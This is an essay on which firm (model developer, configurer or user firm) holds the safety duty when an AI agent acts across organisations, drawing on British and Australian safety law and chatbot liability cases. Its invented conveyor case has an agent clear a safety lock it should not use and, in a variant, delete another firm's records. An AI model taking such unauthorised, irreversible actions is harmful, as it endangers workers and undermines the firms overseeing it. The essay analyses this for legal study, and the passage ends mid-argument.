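# Who is the accountable duty holder when an AI agent acts across organizations

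## What a duty holder is, and the three firms behind an AI agent

In occupational safety law, a duty holder is a person or firm that must control a risk before anyone is harmed. An employer with an unguarded saw is a duty holder, and so is a landlord in charge of a factory's fire escapes. A safety regulator can order either to fix the problem. In Britain, Australia and several other countries, a prosecutor can also take them to court if they do not, even if there has been no accident.

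AI agents make it harder to say who the duty holder is. An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks on its own, using a general-purpose AI model to choose each step. One agent usually involves several firms. The developer trains the model, the configurer turns it into an agent for a particular kind of work, and the user firm puts that agent to work in its business. The agent may then act inside the systems of an outside firm, which chose none of its settings. If someone there gets hurt, the duty to have prevented it might lie with the user firm, the developer, the configurer, all three, or one firm that the law or the parties named beforehand. Each answer has a serious case behind it, and safety law is a sensible place to test them because legislators and judges have spent fifty years dividing duties among firms that share a site, a machine or a job.

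### General duties in place of detailed rules

A British committee did much to shape the modern idea of a duty holder. In May 1970 the government asked Lord Robens, then chairman of the National Coal Board, to lead a review of safety at work. Around 1,000 people were dying at work each year and about half a million were being injured. *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), usually called the Robens Report, listed "too much law" as the first defect of the existing system. The committee counted nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate regulations. In England alone, five government departments and seven inspectorates shared the work of enforcing them. Some of the rules governed trades that had nearly disappeared, such as the File-Cutting by Hand Regulations of 1903, while about five million workers had no statutory protection.

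The detailed regulations also did not cover many causes of injury. Factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months in 1966 and recorded 270 reportable accidents, but could attribute only 50 to a clear breach of a regulation.

One of the committee's examples is relevant to arguments about who is in charge of a risk. At Dudgeons Wharf, where contractors were demolishing empty oil tanks, a factory inspector could not tell whether the rules for factories or the rules for construction applied, so he referred the question to his superiors. They still had not answered it two weeks later, when a tank exploded. The committee objected that officials had to decide which rules applied when the urgent question was which experts could best advise on the tanks. It did not blame the explosion on the delay.

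The committee proposed to start from responsibility and leave most of the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to change than statutes. It held that responsibility lay first with "those who create the risks and those who work with them". A new Act should therefore open with broad duties on everyone with "control over the conditions and circumstances in which work is performed", applying whether or not a specific regulation covered the matter. Some lawyers objected that this would only write down the existing common law, and the committee replied that few laymen knew it.

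Parliament followed most of this advice in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health and safety of its employees. Section 3 requires an employer to conduct its undertaking (the business or activity it carries on, including work it has others do) so as not to expose people it does not employ to risks to their health or safety. Section 4 covers anyone who has control "to any extent" of a workplace or the plant in it, and a firm with a contractual obligation to maintain a machine counts as having control to the extent of that obligation. Designers and suppliers also have duties. Nearly all of these duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable".

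Section 3 matters most for AI agents because it applies whatever tool a firm uses. A business is conducting its undertaking whether it exposes a visitor to danger through a forklift, a subcontractor or a piece of software, so a regulator does not have to wait for a rule about agents. The drawback is that the duty is vague, and the Robens committee itself conceded that imprecise law creates uncertainty. Opinion on the whole approach remains divided. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*, written fifty years after the report, records admirers who call the change transformational and critics who call its philosophy naive.

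### Duty, liability and accountability

A duty to prevent harm is different from liability, which is the obligation to pay for harm afterwards. A firm that runs a dangerous conveyor for a year without an accident has breached its duty but owes nobody compensation. The difference also matters in practice, because an insurer can pay a claim but cannot be at the conveyor to check its guard.

*R v EGS Ltd* (2009), a prosecution over a pair of electric gates that reached the Court of Appeal, shows how far a safety duty differs from an ordinary claim for damages. In April 2006 a nine-year-old boy leaned through a 160-millimetre gap beside the closed gates of a block of flats and pressed the exit button on the inner face of the pillar. As the gates opened, the gap narrowed and the gate crushed him against the pillar. Prosecutors charged three firms under section 3: the main contractor, the firm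 that made and installed the gates, and EGS, a small company that had fitted the electrical parts. EGS's only director had agreed where the button should go, but he had no part in the design change that created the gap. He later saw the gap but did not recognise it as a hazard.

The trial judge threw out the section 3 charge against EGS because he thought the prosecution could show neither that the risk was foreseeable nor that EGS's conduct was sufficiently connected to the accident. The appeal judges held that he had asked the wrong questions and sent the charge back for trial. Prosecutors had to prove that EGS exposed people to a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful, but not that it caused the death. Once they had proved the exposure, section 40 of the Act required EGS to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

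An injury makes such a case much easier to bring, because the accident is strong evidence of the risk. If no one has been hurt, prosecutors must identify the particular risk and show how the firm fell short. The appeal judges took this point from the House of Lords' decision in *R v Chargot* the year before. The risk must also be real. The same judgment cites a case in which the courts set aside a headmaster's conviction over a pupil's slip on a playground step, because the school had not exposed the child to any real risk.

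Breaching the 1974 Act is a crime. Designing Buildings' *Health and safety at work etc act 1974* puts the maximum penalty at two years in prison and an unlimited fine. But Robens and his colleagues had little faith in prosecution, which they thought was a slow way to get a known danger fixed. They wanted to reserve it for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences and have inspectors rely mostly on notices that order a firm to improve or to stop, so a duty holder is more likely to deal with an inspector than to appear in court.

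Accountability is a looser word than duty or liability. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues separate four senses of responsibility that engineers and lawyers often confuse. Role responsibility means the obligations that come with a position. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. Legal responsibility covers compensation, court orders and punishment. Moral responsibility, as they treat it, means being answerable to others who can properly demand a justification. A safety duty is a role responsibility enforced by criminal law. The accountable firm is the one that a regulator, a court or an injured person can call on to explain what it did, and it may have a good explanation and deserve no blame.

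On this account, an AI system can be causally responsible for an accident but never morally answerable for it, so the agent itself cannot be the duty holder. Ryan and colleagues wrote about purpose-built systems such as driverless cars and set general-purpose models aside, though they thought some of the same problems might arise with those models. One is the problem of "many hands", where so many people contribute to a complex system that it becomes difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result.

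### What "reasonably practicable" requires

The usual definition comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Joseph Edwards, a timberman, died in a coal mine when part of the side of an underground roadway, which had no timber supports, fell on him. Lord Justice Asquith said the mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner avoids liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

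The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, still builds on that passage. HSE's staff guide *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP is short for "as low as reasonably practicable") gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 is obviously not. Most real decisions fall between these extremes, and an invented example shows how to do the sums for them.

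Suppose software can release the lock that keeps a machine switched off during repairs. Having a person approve each release would cost £30,000 a year, mostly in staff time, and would remove a 1-in-200 yearly chance of a harm valued at £2 million. That is an expected saving of £10,000 a year (£2,000,000 ÷ 200). The approval step costs three times what it saves, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Safety law still requires the firm to adopt it unless the firm can show that a three-to-one ratio of cost to benefit is *grossly* disproportionate.

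The courts have never fixed how far costs may exceed benefits before a firm can refuse a safety measure, and HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis sets no formula. The guidance does include some rules of thumb, which go back to HSE's evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Where workers are at risk, costs may be up to three times the benefits. For members of the public, the factor is two if the risk is low and ten if it is high. The approval step is exactly at the limit for workers, so a firm that refused it on these figures would risk breaching its duty. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, recommends a factor of ten unless a company has already set its own. At that factor, a firm would have to pay up to £100,000 a year for the same step. Pipeline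 accidents can kill many people at once, which partly explains the higher factor.

The £2 million needs more scrutiny than the factor. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a workplace death at £2,264,000 and of an injury causing a week or more off work at £45,600. UKOPA adjusts HSE's 2001 benchmark of £1 million for inflation and gets about £2.5 million for a death. So £2 million is roughly the value of a life. If the likely result is an average long-absence injury, the expected harm falls to £228 a year and the approval step costs about 130 times what it saves. If one accident in ten were fatal and the rest were injuries of that kind, the ratio would be about 22. The severity of the accident matters far more here than whether the limit is three or ten. The averages may well understate the harm from the machine, since a crushed arm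 is worse than the typical injury behind the £45,600, and HSE advises users to check whether its categories suit the harm they are assessing.

HSE inspectors look first to established good practice. They do not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument or as a reason to fall below existing standards, so a warehouse with sound procedures for isolating machinery could not use the sums above to abandon them. For new technology, good practice may not exist yet. Ryan and colleagues found little consensus on what counts as good practice for safety-critical machine learning, despite a catalogue of more than 400 standards. Without established good practice, firms must compare the risk with the sacrifice from first principles, and estimates like 1 in 200 become more important to the decision.

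There is some doubt about the legal footing of the *Edwards* test. SHP Online's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, decided 25 years before the 1974 Act, and that HSE has carried its test over into criminal law. Elsewhere, legislators have spelled the test out. WorkSafe Victoria's *General duties relating to health and safety* lists what a duty holder in that Australian state must weigh: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what the duty holder knows or ought reasonably to know about the risk and ways to reduce it, whether those ways are available and suitable, and what they cost. The explicit inclusion of knowledge matters a good deal when the firms behind one agent know very different things.

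### What each firm sets, knows and can stop

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program gives it a task, standing instructions and a list of tools for actions such as searching a database or updating a record. The model responds with a request to use one of the tools. The program carries out the request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. The model chooses the steps, but it can act only through the tools and accounts that somebody has connected to it.

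Control over the agent therefore lies in several places. In a typical arrangement the division looks like this:

| Firm | Sets | Knows | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and built-in limits; the terms on which others may use it | How the model fails in tests and across many customers, but little about any one site | The model itself, for one customer or for all, if it runs the model on its own servers |
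| Configurer | Instructions, tools, permissions and any approval steps | What the agent is able to do, and the faults its customers report | A tool, a permission or the whole agent |
| User firm | The task, the accounts it hands over and the staff who watch the agent | Its premises, its machines and who is working there | The agent's work for its business, and often the machine |
| Outside firm | None of the agent's settings; only access to its own systems | Where its own staff are and what they are doing, but perhaps not that an agent is involved | The agent's login, if someone notices in time |

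In practice, a single firm may fill two of these roles, as when a large warehouse company configures its own agent or an AI laboratory sells a finished one. The developer's control over a model also depends on how it releases it. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it cannot switch off the copies, but if it hosts the model, it can replace it overnight, and an agent may then behave differently even though nobody else has changed it.

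A more serious problem is that no one has all the facts needed for the calculation. The developer may have seen the model misread completion notes at a hundred other businesses without knowing that the warehouse uses such notes to release a conveyor, and the warehouse has never heard of those errors. Costs also differ by firm. A configurer that could build an equally effective check into its product once, for 50 customers running the same risk, would weigh the cost of that work against £500,000 of expected harm a year, while a single warehouse would weigh the cost of its own check against £10,000 a year.

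The word "deployer" has different meanings across the laws and the academic literature. In the European Union's AI Act, a deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, which here means the user firm. Some other writers use the word for the business that builds a product on someone else's model and releases it, which is the configurer. AI laboratories also speak of "deploying" a model when they put it on the market. A rule that deployers must keep a human in charge could therefore apply to the warehouse in one text and to its software supplier in another. "Provider" is also ambiguous. The AI Act uses it for the developer of a general-purpose model and for a firm that places a finished AI system on the market, which can be the configurer.

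### The conveyor case

One invented accident makes it possible to compare the rival answers on the same facts.

A warehouse operator, the user firm, uses an AI agent to manage maintenance. A software house, the configurer, built the agent on a model trained by an AI laboratory, the developer. An outside contractor maintains the operator's conveyors and keeps its own electronic job system. While a repair job is open in that system, a safety lock keeps the conveyor's power off. The agent has an account in the system so that it can book visits and close finished jobs, but its permissions also let it clear the lock without anyone's approval.

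The contractor's technician is working on a conveyor when the agent wrongly treats the job as finished and clears the lock. The conveyor restarts and injures the technician.

Each firm can blame another. The laboratory did not know that its model was being used near a conveyor. The software house granted the permission but did not run the warehouse. The warehouse operator did not write the agent's instructions. The contractor configured nothing, but it employs the technician, so it has its own section 2 duty, and its system accepted the agent's command. After *EGS*, none of these firms could defeat a charge under the general duties merely by showing that someone else caused the accident. Prosecutors would ask whether the firm's own undertaking had exposed the technician to a real risk, and the firm would then have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

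In a second version, nobody gets hurt. The same agent, using the same account, deletes the contractor's maintenance records, and the contractor spends £400,000 restoring them and making good the disruption. The chain of firms and the missing approval step are the same, but section 3 covers risks to health or safety, not lost files or the cost of recovering from their loss. The deletion would create a safety risk if it left a later technician unaware of a dangerous fault.

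Financial losses can still affect the safety calculation, because HSE's guidance lets a firm subtract savings unrelated to safety from the cost of a precaution. Suppose the £30,000 approval step would also remove a 1-in-200 yearly chance of the deletion, and the contractor could recover its loss from whichever firm was paying for the step. That firm would save an expected £2,000 a year, which would reduce its net cost to £28,000. The ratio of cost to safety benefit would then fall from 3 to 2.8, just inside HSE's rule of thumb for workers.

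## The case for the firm the agent acts for

The warehouse operator is the obvious first candidate for the duty in the conveyor case. It chose to hand its maintenance planning to software, and it keeps any savings. It knows which of its machines can crush someone, and it can stop the agent from working on any of them. The laboratory and the software house earn fees, but neither decides whether an agent should be used on a particular conveyor.

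Moving the duty elsewhere would also create a bad incentive. Suppose the operator used to employ a planner who released the locks. Safety law would have required the operator to train and supervise that planner. If replacing the planner with software shifted the duty to a supplier, the operator could shed a criminal duty by buying a subscription, and it would have less reason to check the software than it had to check the planner.

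Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) similarly argues that a company would be liable in civil law for the mistakes of people it hired to write its summaries, so the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it (here, the user firm). The analogy is imperfect because an employer's liability for an employee usually depends on the employee having committed a legal wrong, which software cannot do. Safety law avoids this problem by putting the duty on the firm itself. The leading British case on this concerns a fire in a chemical tank.

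### A contractor's work as part of the client's undertaking

In June 1990 Associated Octel had shut down its chemical plant at Ellesmere Port for annual maintenance, and a contractor, Resin Glass Products, was repairing the lining of a tank. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1996), one of the contractor's employees, Mr Cuthbert, was cleaning the lining with acetone from an old paint bucket when his light bulb broke and ignited the vapour. The flash fire burned him badly. Prosecutors charged Octel under section 3, although Cuthbert worked for the contractor.

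Octel's safety procedure required contractors to fill in a form before every job and get permission from Octel's engineers, who would consider what precautions the work needed. But the prosecution produced evidence that Octel ran this "permit to work" system perfunctorily. Octel had given Cuthbert protective clothing and a face mask, but not a special air lamp, a closed container for the acetone or forced ventilation for the tank.

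Octel argued that it had no case to answer because section 3 depended on control, and a client has no right to control how an independent contractor works. The case reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, where Lord Hoffmann replied that Octel had confused two ideas. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for someone else's wrongs, whereas section 3 imposes a duty on the employer itself, defined by the conduct of its undertaking. Octel's undertaking was running a chemical plant, which included getting the tank repaired. An employer that brings in a contractor for such work must therefore insist on whatever reasonably practicable conditions will avoid the risks.

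The Court of Appeal had already upheld the conviction. In *Regina v Associated Octel Ltd*, Lord Justice Stuart-Smith said that if such an operation puts a contractor's workers or the public at risk, the firm is liable on the face of it unless it can show that it did what was reasonably practicable. XpertHR's *Employers liable under HSW Act for risks caused by contractors* reads both courts as ruling that an employer cannot delegate its section 3 duty.

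Under *Regina v Associated Octel Ltd*, whether a contractor's job is part of the client's business is a question of fact for the jury, so not every job will count. The law lords thought the trial judge was wrong not to leave that question to the jury, but they upheld the conviction because a properly instructed jury could only have found that the work was part of Octel's business.

Mrs Justice Smith had taken a narrower view in the High Court in 1994, in *RMC Roadstone Products Ltd v Jester*. A company had engaged contractors to repair a building, and they offered to reuse asbestos sheets from a disused factory next door. She set aside the company's conviction, holding that "mere capacity or opportunity to exercise control" was not enough. A client had to exercise some actual control over the activity or be under a duty to do so. If the client left the contractor to work as it saw fit, the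 work was wholly the contractor's undertaking. The House of Lords doubted that decision in *Octel*.

### From a contractor to an agent

Lord Hoffmann's reasoning fits an AI agent at least as well as it fits a contractor. Keeping conveyors in repair is part of running a warehouse, whether a person or a program books the visits. Octel could at least point to another business doing the work, whereas software has no undertaking of its own. If the operator compared the software house to Resin Glass Products, on the ground that it sells maintenance planning as a service, that would put the operator in the position of Octel, which lost. Even the *Roadstone* test may not help the operator, since it sets the agent's tasks and provides its accounts, which looks a lot like actual control.

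It also makes little difference that the agent acted inside the contractor's job system. Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* does not limit the duty to the firm's own premises or computers, and the technician was working on the operator's conveyor anyway.

Octel's permit system closely resembles the approval step missing from the conveyor case, since both require a person to look at a dangerous job before it goes ahead. *Octel* is also a warning about approval steps that are only a formality. An operator whose supervisor clicks "approve" on every request from the agent would struggle to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable, even if it blamed the supervisor.

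The operator has a harder job than Octel, which could tell a contractor not to carry acetone in an open bucket and expect the contractor to understand. An agent clearly told never to release the lock during a repair may still release it because it has wrongly concluded that the repair is over. An instruction alone is therefore a weak control. The operator needs to make sure that the agent's account cannot release the lock at all, or cannot release it without a person's approval.

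The operator should probably also tell the contractor what the agent can do. In *R v Swan Hunter Shipbuilders* (1982), which the law lords considered in *Octel*, the defendants had not warned a contractor's workers about a fire risk from oxygen-enriched air. One of the workers accidentally started a fire that killed eight people, and the court convicted the defendants. If a contractor does not know that an agent can release its locks, it has no reason to tell its technicians to isolate the power by hand as well.

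This argument relies on general wording and old cases. HSE calls the scope of section 3 "very broad" and has a separate policy on when to enforce it. Legislators in New South Wales were more explicit.

### The New South Wales Act of 2026

Australian safety law places its main duty on a "person conducting a business or undertaking" (PCBU), which can be a company or an individual. In February 2026, New South Wales became the first Australian state to add specific duties about AI. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". That would cover any AI agent and much ordinary office technology. The original bill also listed "software", but according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, parliament removed the word over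 concerns that it could cover email.

The new section 19(3)(c1) extends the existing primary duty of care. A PCBU must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. Section 21A deals with systems that allocate work. The PCBU must ensure, to the same standard, that the allocation does not endanger workers, and it must consider whether the system leads to:

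- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable performance metrics
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination.

Both duties fall on the business that uses the system. Neither provision mentions the firms that trained or configured the model, although designers have their own duties elsewhere in Australian law. Holding Redlich, a law firm, advises that responsibility rests with the PCBU even if an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work. Ms Cotsis, the minister who took the bill through the lower house, told members that if businesses "delegate tasks to an algorithm which creates harm", managers are responsible for the human impact.

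The duty protects more than a firm's own employees. It covers workers whom the PCBU engages or causes to be engaged, and workers whose activities it influences or directs, according to the state regulator SafeWork NSW's summary, *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. A contractor's technician would normally qualify. The new provisions do not cover customers and passers-by, because they are not workers. They have to rely on the older general duty, which protects other people whom the work may affect, according to Safe Work Australia's national guidance on AI.

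Union officials who hold safety entry permits could already inspect a digital system relevant to a suspected breach. The Act also lets them require the PCBU to give "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect it, after at least 48 hours' and at most 14 days' notice. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to A$66,770, but it need not help if doing so would break another state or federal law. Business groups fear that officials will get into emails and payroll files, and the opposition coalition has promised to repeal the changes if it wins office. An official could use the power to discover an unsafe permission given to an agent like the warehouse's before anyone is hurt, but would probably learn much less about why the underlying model makes mistakes.

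Most of the Act had not come into force by the middle of 2026. It received assent on 18 February, but only the provisions needed to prepare guidelines on the union power started then. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* states that everything else, including the two duties, cannot start until at least a month after the regulator publishes those guidelines, and that three stages of consultation are planned before publication. Holding Redlich thinks the Act could allow the duties to start sooner. In July, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Is AI raising the bar on your WHS obligations?* still described the changes as "impending".

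The delay may make little difference to who holds the duty. Mallesons notes that many commentators think the existing primary duty was already broad enough to cover AI, and the state's treasurer presented the bill as a way to put that "beyond doubt". The details could also change. ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement from Australia's union federation, reports that a national review in October called for a strategy on AI and emerging technologies. If the national model laws are changed to cover the same matters, the New South Wales minister must review the Act.

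### Firms that blamed their software

Civil cases deal with compensation and court orders rather than prevention, but they show how judges respond when a firm tries to avoid responsibility for harm by blaming its software.

The best-known early example is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which British Columbia's small-claims tribunal decided in February 2024. As Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* recounts, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after their grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for a bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Air Canada's staff later refused Moffatt the fare because the airline did not allow applications after purchase, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference.

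Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". According to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and had lost money as a result.

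Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, points out that the tribunal apparently heard no evidence about who had designed or programmed the chatbot. The tribunal therefore never had to choose between the airline and a supplier, though it did reject the idea that software could take the blame.

A German ruling on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates in response to searches, leaves the same question open for a different reason. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich granted a preliminary injunction to two publishers whom the summaries had wrongly linked to scams. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected Google's argument that users should check the facts themselves. TechYes' *A German court says Google’s responsible for false AI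 search results* (2026) reports that the court considered only Google able to check the statements, at least against the websites they drew on.

The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words* summarizes the ruling as placing responsibility on "the company that built it", but Google was also the company that used it. Google developed the model, turned it into a product and ran it in its own search business, so the court did not have to decide which role mattered. The court's point about checking is still relevant to the conveyor case, because the operator could have checked the agent's conclusion by asking the technician whether the repair was finished. Google's appeal was still pending in June.

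DLA Piper (2026) sees a possible trend towards strict liability for what chatbots say on companies' own websites in the Canadian and German decisions. It warns companies that they may not be able to argue that a developer or vendor is *solely* responsible. It also describes a rule in California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". That rule applies to firms that developed, modified or used the system, so it removes a defence without settling which of them is responsible. Both chatbot cases also concerned false statements on a firm's own website, which is quite different from an agent operating a safety lock through another company's job system.

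### Risks the user firm cannot see or change

The main objection to making the user firm the duty holder is that it may have to answer for risks it can neither see nor change. The warehouse operator does not hear about the model's errors at other businesses and has no say over when the laboratory changes the model. It can switch the agent off, but that only helps if someone notices the mistake before the conveyor moves. Holding Redlich expects businesses in New South Wales to rely on their suppliers to assess digital systems, so the firm with the duty would depend on another firm to tell it where the danger was.

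British law already answers part of this complaint. In *Austin Rover v HM Inspector of Factories* (1990), the House of Lords held that what is reasonably practicable depends partly on the foreseeable risk of injury and the cost of preventing it. CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act* reports that the Court of Appeal later preferred that approach in the HTM case. After *EGS*, prosecutors need not prove that a risk was foreseeable, but a firm can still argue in its defence that nobody in its position could have foreseen it. That defence is fairer to the user firm, but it leaves the technician no safer. If the user firm were the only duty holder, no one would have a duty to deal with a danger that only the developer knew about.

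A good argument for placing the duty on the user firm is that only the firm can decide not to use the agent. It has less of a choice if every product on the market has the same fault, or if the agent arrives as an update to software the firm already depends on.

Narrowing the agent's permissions is usually more practical. The operator could do this without knowing anything about language models, by asking the contractor for an account that can book visits and close jobs but cannot release locks. Safe Work Australia suggests human oversight and audits to check that a system is working as planned. It also requires businesses to review their controls before a change that is likely to bring new risks, such as a software update. A user firm can do that only if it knows the update is coming, so it would need its supplier to promise advance notice.

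The operator can also demand information. Under Australia's model laws, designers of AI must tell the businesses that use their products what hazards they have identified and how to control them. Without a law like that, a small warehouse has little leverage over a large laboratory. It may receive only a general error rate, which doesn't help much in deciding whether an agent is safe near a conveyor.

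I think the objection is weak for some faults and strong for others.

Any warehouse manager could foresee that an agent might release a lock while someone is still inside the machine, even without knowing why a model misreads completion notes. It would be much harder to foresee that an updated model had begun to rank urgent repairs below routine ones, leaving dangerous faults unrepaired for weeks. A duty on the user firm alone would do little about that kind of failure.

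### The operator's position in the conveyor case

In the first version of the conveyor case, a British prosecutor would have a strong case against the warehouse operator. Conveyor maintenance is part of the operator's undertaking, the technician is not its employee, and the restart posed a real risk. The operator might argue that the £30,000 approval step was too expensive, but a cheaper precaution may work just as well.

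Suppose the agent's account cannot release locks, so the technician does it in person at the end of each repair. If that takes five minutes at £60 an hour, it costs £5 a time, or £2,000 a year for 400 repairs. That is a fifth of the £10,000 of expected yearly harm it would prevent in the original example, which values every accident at £2 million. HSE's averages are £2,264,000 for a death and £45,600 for a long-absence injury. If only one accident in ten were fatal and the rest were long-absence injuries, the average accident would cost £267,440 and the expected harm would be about £1,340 a year. The precaution would then cost about 1.5 times what it saves, which is still well within HSE's rule of thumb for workers. The operator would have a serious argument about cost only if every accident were an average long-absence injury, which would raise the ratio to nearly nine. Even then, established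 practice for isolating machinery would take priority.

The New South Wales Act would place the duty on the same firm. The operator caused the technician to be engaged and was using a digital work system when the agent released the lock, so section 19(3)(c1) would apply once it is in force. Section 21A probably would not apply, because releasing a lock does not allocate work. It might apply if the agent had booked the technician for so many repairs that exhaustion contributed to the accident.

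In the second version, neither safety statute covers the contractor's lost records, so the contractor would have to sue to recover its £400,000. *Moffatt* suggests that the operator would have a poor defence if it blamed the agent, though a Canadian small-claims decision does not bind an English court. The contractor would still need to show that the operator had broken their contract or been careless, perhaps by letting the agent use an account that could delete records when it only had to book visits and close jobs.

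## The case for the developer of the model

The laboratory can correct a fault in the model by retraining it. If an updated model ranks urgent repairs below routine ones, the warehouse operator can only switch the agent off, and the software house can only build checks around it. If the laboratory also hosts the model, the correction reaches every customer at once, including those that never noticed the fault.

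The developer is also much more likely than any one warehouse to notice a fault in the model. In the earlier example, each warehouse has a 1-in-200 chance of an accident each year, so more than half would go a hundred years without one. If 1,000 warehouses used agents built on the same model, there would be about five accidents a year. A developer that collected reports from all of them could see a pattern fairly quickly, and its own tests might have revealed the fault before release.

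Cost is another reason to make the developer the duty holder. If each of the 1,000 warehouses faces £10,000 of expected harm a year, the total is £10 million. If the developer could halve that harm by spending £3 million a year on training and testing, it would prevent £5 million of harm a year, and the spending would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit test. A single warehouse would gain only £5,000 a year from the same work, so it could not justify paying for it.

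That estimate values every accident at £2 million. If only one accident in ten were fatal and the rest were average long-absence injuries, the work would prevent about £670,000 of harm a year and cost about 4.5 times that amount, which is above HSE's rule of thumb of three times for workers. Having technicians release the locks themselves would be cheaper, at £2 million a year in total for the 1,000 warehouses, and would remove the whole risk. The case for holding the developer accountable is stronger where no permission setting would help, as when a model puts dangerous faults at the bottom of the repair list.

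### Duties to design, test and inform

Safety law already puts duties on firms that never visit the workplace. Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* applies to anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an "article for use at work". These are upstream duties, and they have several parts:

- The firm must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the article is safe when people at work set, use, clean or maintain it.
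- It must carry out, or arrange, the testing needed to achieve that.
- It must give customers adequate information about the uses for which it designed or tested the article, and about the conditions for using it safely.
- It must send them revised information if a serious risk comes to light later.

Designers and manufacturers must also do any research needed to discover risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, to eliminate or reduce them.

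For a language model, testing might mean measuring how often an agent reports an unfinished job as finished. The laboratory would then have to give the result to the software house, and warn it if an update made the errors more common. An inspector could require any of these steps before anyone was hurt.

Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, the template that most Australian states have adopted, goes into more detail. Sections 22 to 25 give separate duties to designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers of plant, substances and structures. The duties protect people who use the plant at work for its intended purpose, and people nearby who may be affected. Each firm must carry out any necessary "calculations, analysis, testing or examination" or, in some cases, make sure that someone else has done so. It must also pass the results to the next firm in the chain. The EU's AI Act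 already requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to firms that build on those models.

Section 6 also limits a supplier's duties to matters within its control. A customer can also take over part of the design duty by promising in writing to take specified steps that will make the article safe. A line in a laboratory's terms of use forbidding "safety-critical applications" would probably not be enough, because it does not commit the customer to any specific steps.

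### Articles, plant and services

These duties may not apply to a hosted model. The 1974 Act defines an article for use at work as plant designed for people to use or operate at work, or an article designed as a component of such plant. Plant includes machinery, equipment and appliances. A language model on a remote server is hard to fit into that definition.

English judges have had trouble deciding whether even ordinary software counts as goods. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a dispute over a faulty program for administering a local tax, Sir Iain Glidewell said that a disk carrying a program counted as goods but the program alone did not. A customer that uses a model over the internet receives no disk. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product for compensation claims, but British safety law has no such clause.

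A prosecutor could argue that an agent able to release a conveyor's lock has become a component of the conveyor, but the laboratory did not design its model for that purpose. The argument also has to fit the definition of "supply", which covers sale, lease, hire and hire-purchase. The software house pays to send requests to the model and receive answers, which looks more like buying a service.

The Australian wording is more promising. Plant includes machinery, equipment, their components and "anything fitted or connected" to them. An agent that can operate a lock through a job system is arguably connected to the conveyor, and the model is arguably part of the agent. The design duty also covers plant that could reasonably be expected to be used at a workplace, and a laboratory that sells its model to businesses can hardly deny that expectation. Safe Work Australia's guidance assumes that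 designers of AI have these duties, but a court might still decide that a hosted model is a service rather than plant.

If it did, the developer would escape the specific duties to test and inform, but perhaps not safety law altogether. It still conducts an undertaking, and answering requests from other firms' agents is part of it, so section 3 of the 1974 Act could apply directly. As in *EGS*, once prosecutors had shown a real risk, the developer would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. But section 3 is much vaguer than section 6 about what the developer must do, so an inspector would find it harder to insist on a particular test.

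Geography may be a bigger obstacle. The 1974 Act generally applies within Great Britain. Section 6 deals with this for foreign machines by making the importer responsible. But if a British software house sends requests to a model in California, no machine crosses the border and there may be no importer. The software house might then be the nearest upstream firm that a British inspector could visit.

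### What a designer can check and foresee

Australia's High Court considered the limits of a designer's duty in *Slivak v Lurgi* (2001). Mr Slivak was injured while working on a structure designed by the engineering firm Lurgi. South Australian law required the designer to make the structure safe for the people working on it, so far as was reasonably practicable. Mr Slivak's claim against Lurgi failed. Three of the judges said in a joint judgment that "reasonably practicable" limited the duty to matters that the designer had the power to perform or check, so Lurgi did not have to guarantee other firms' work.

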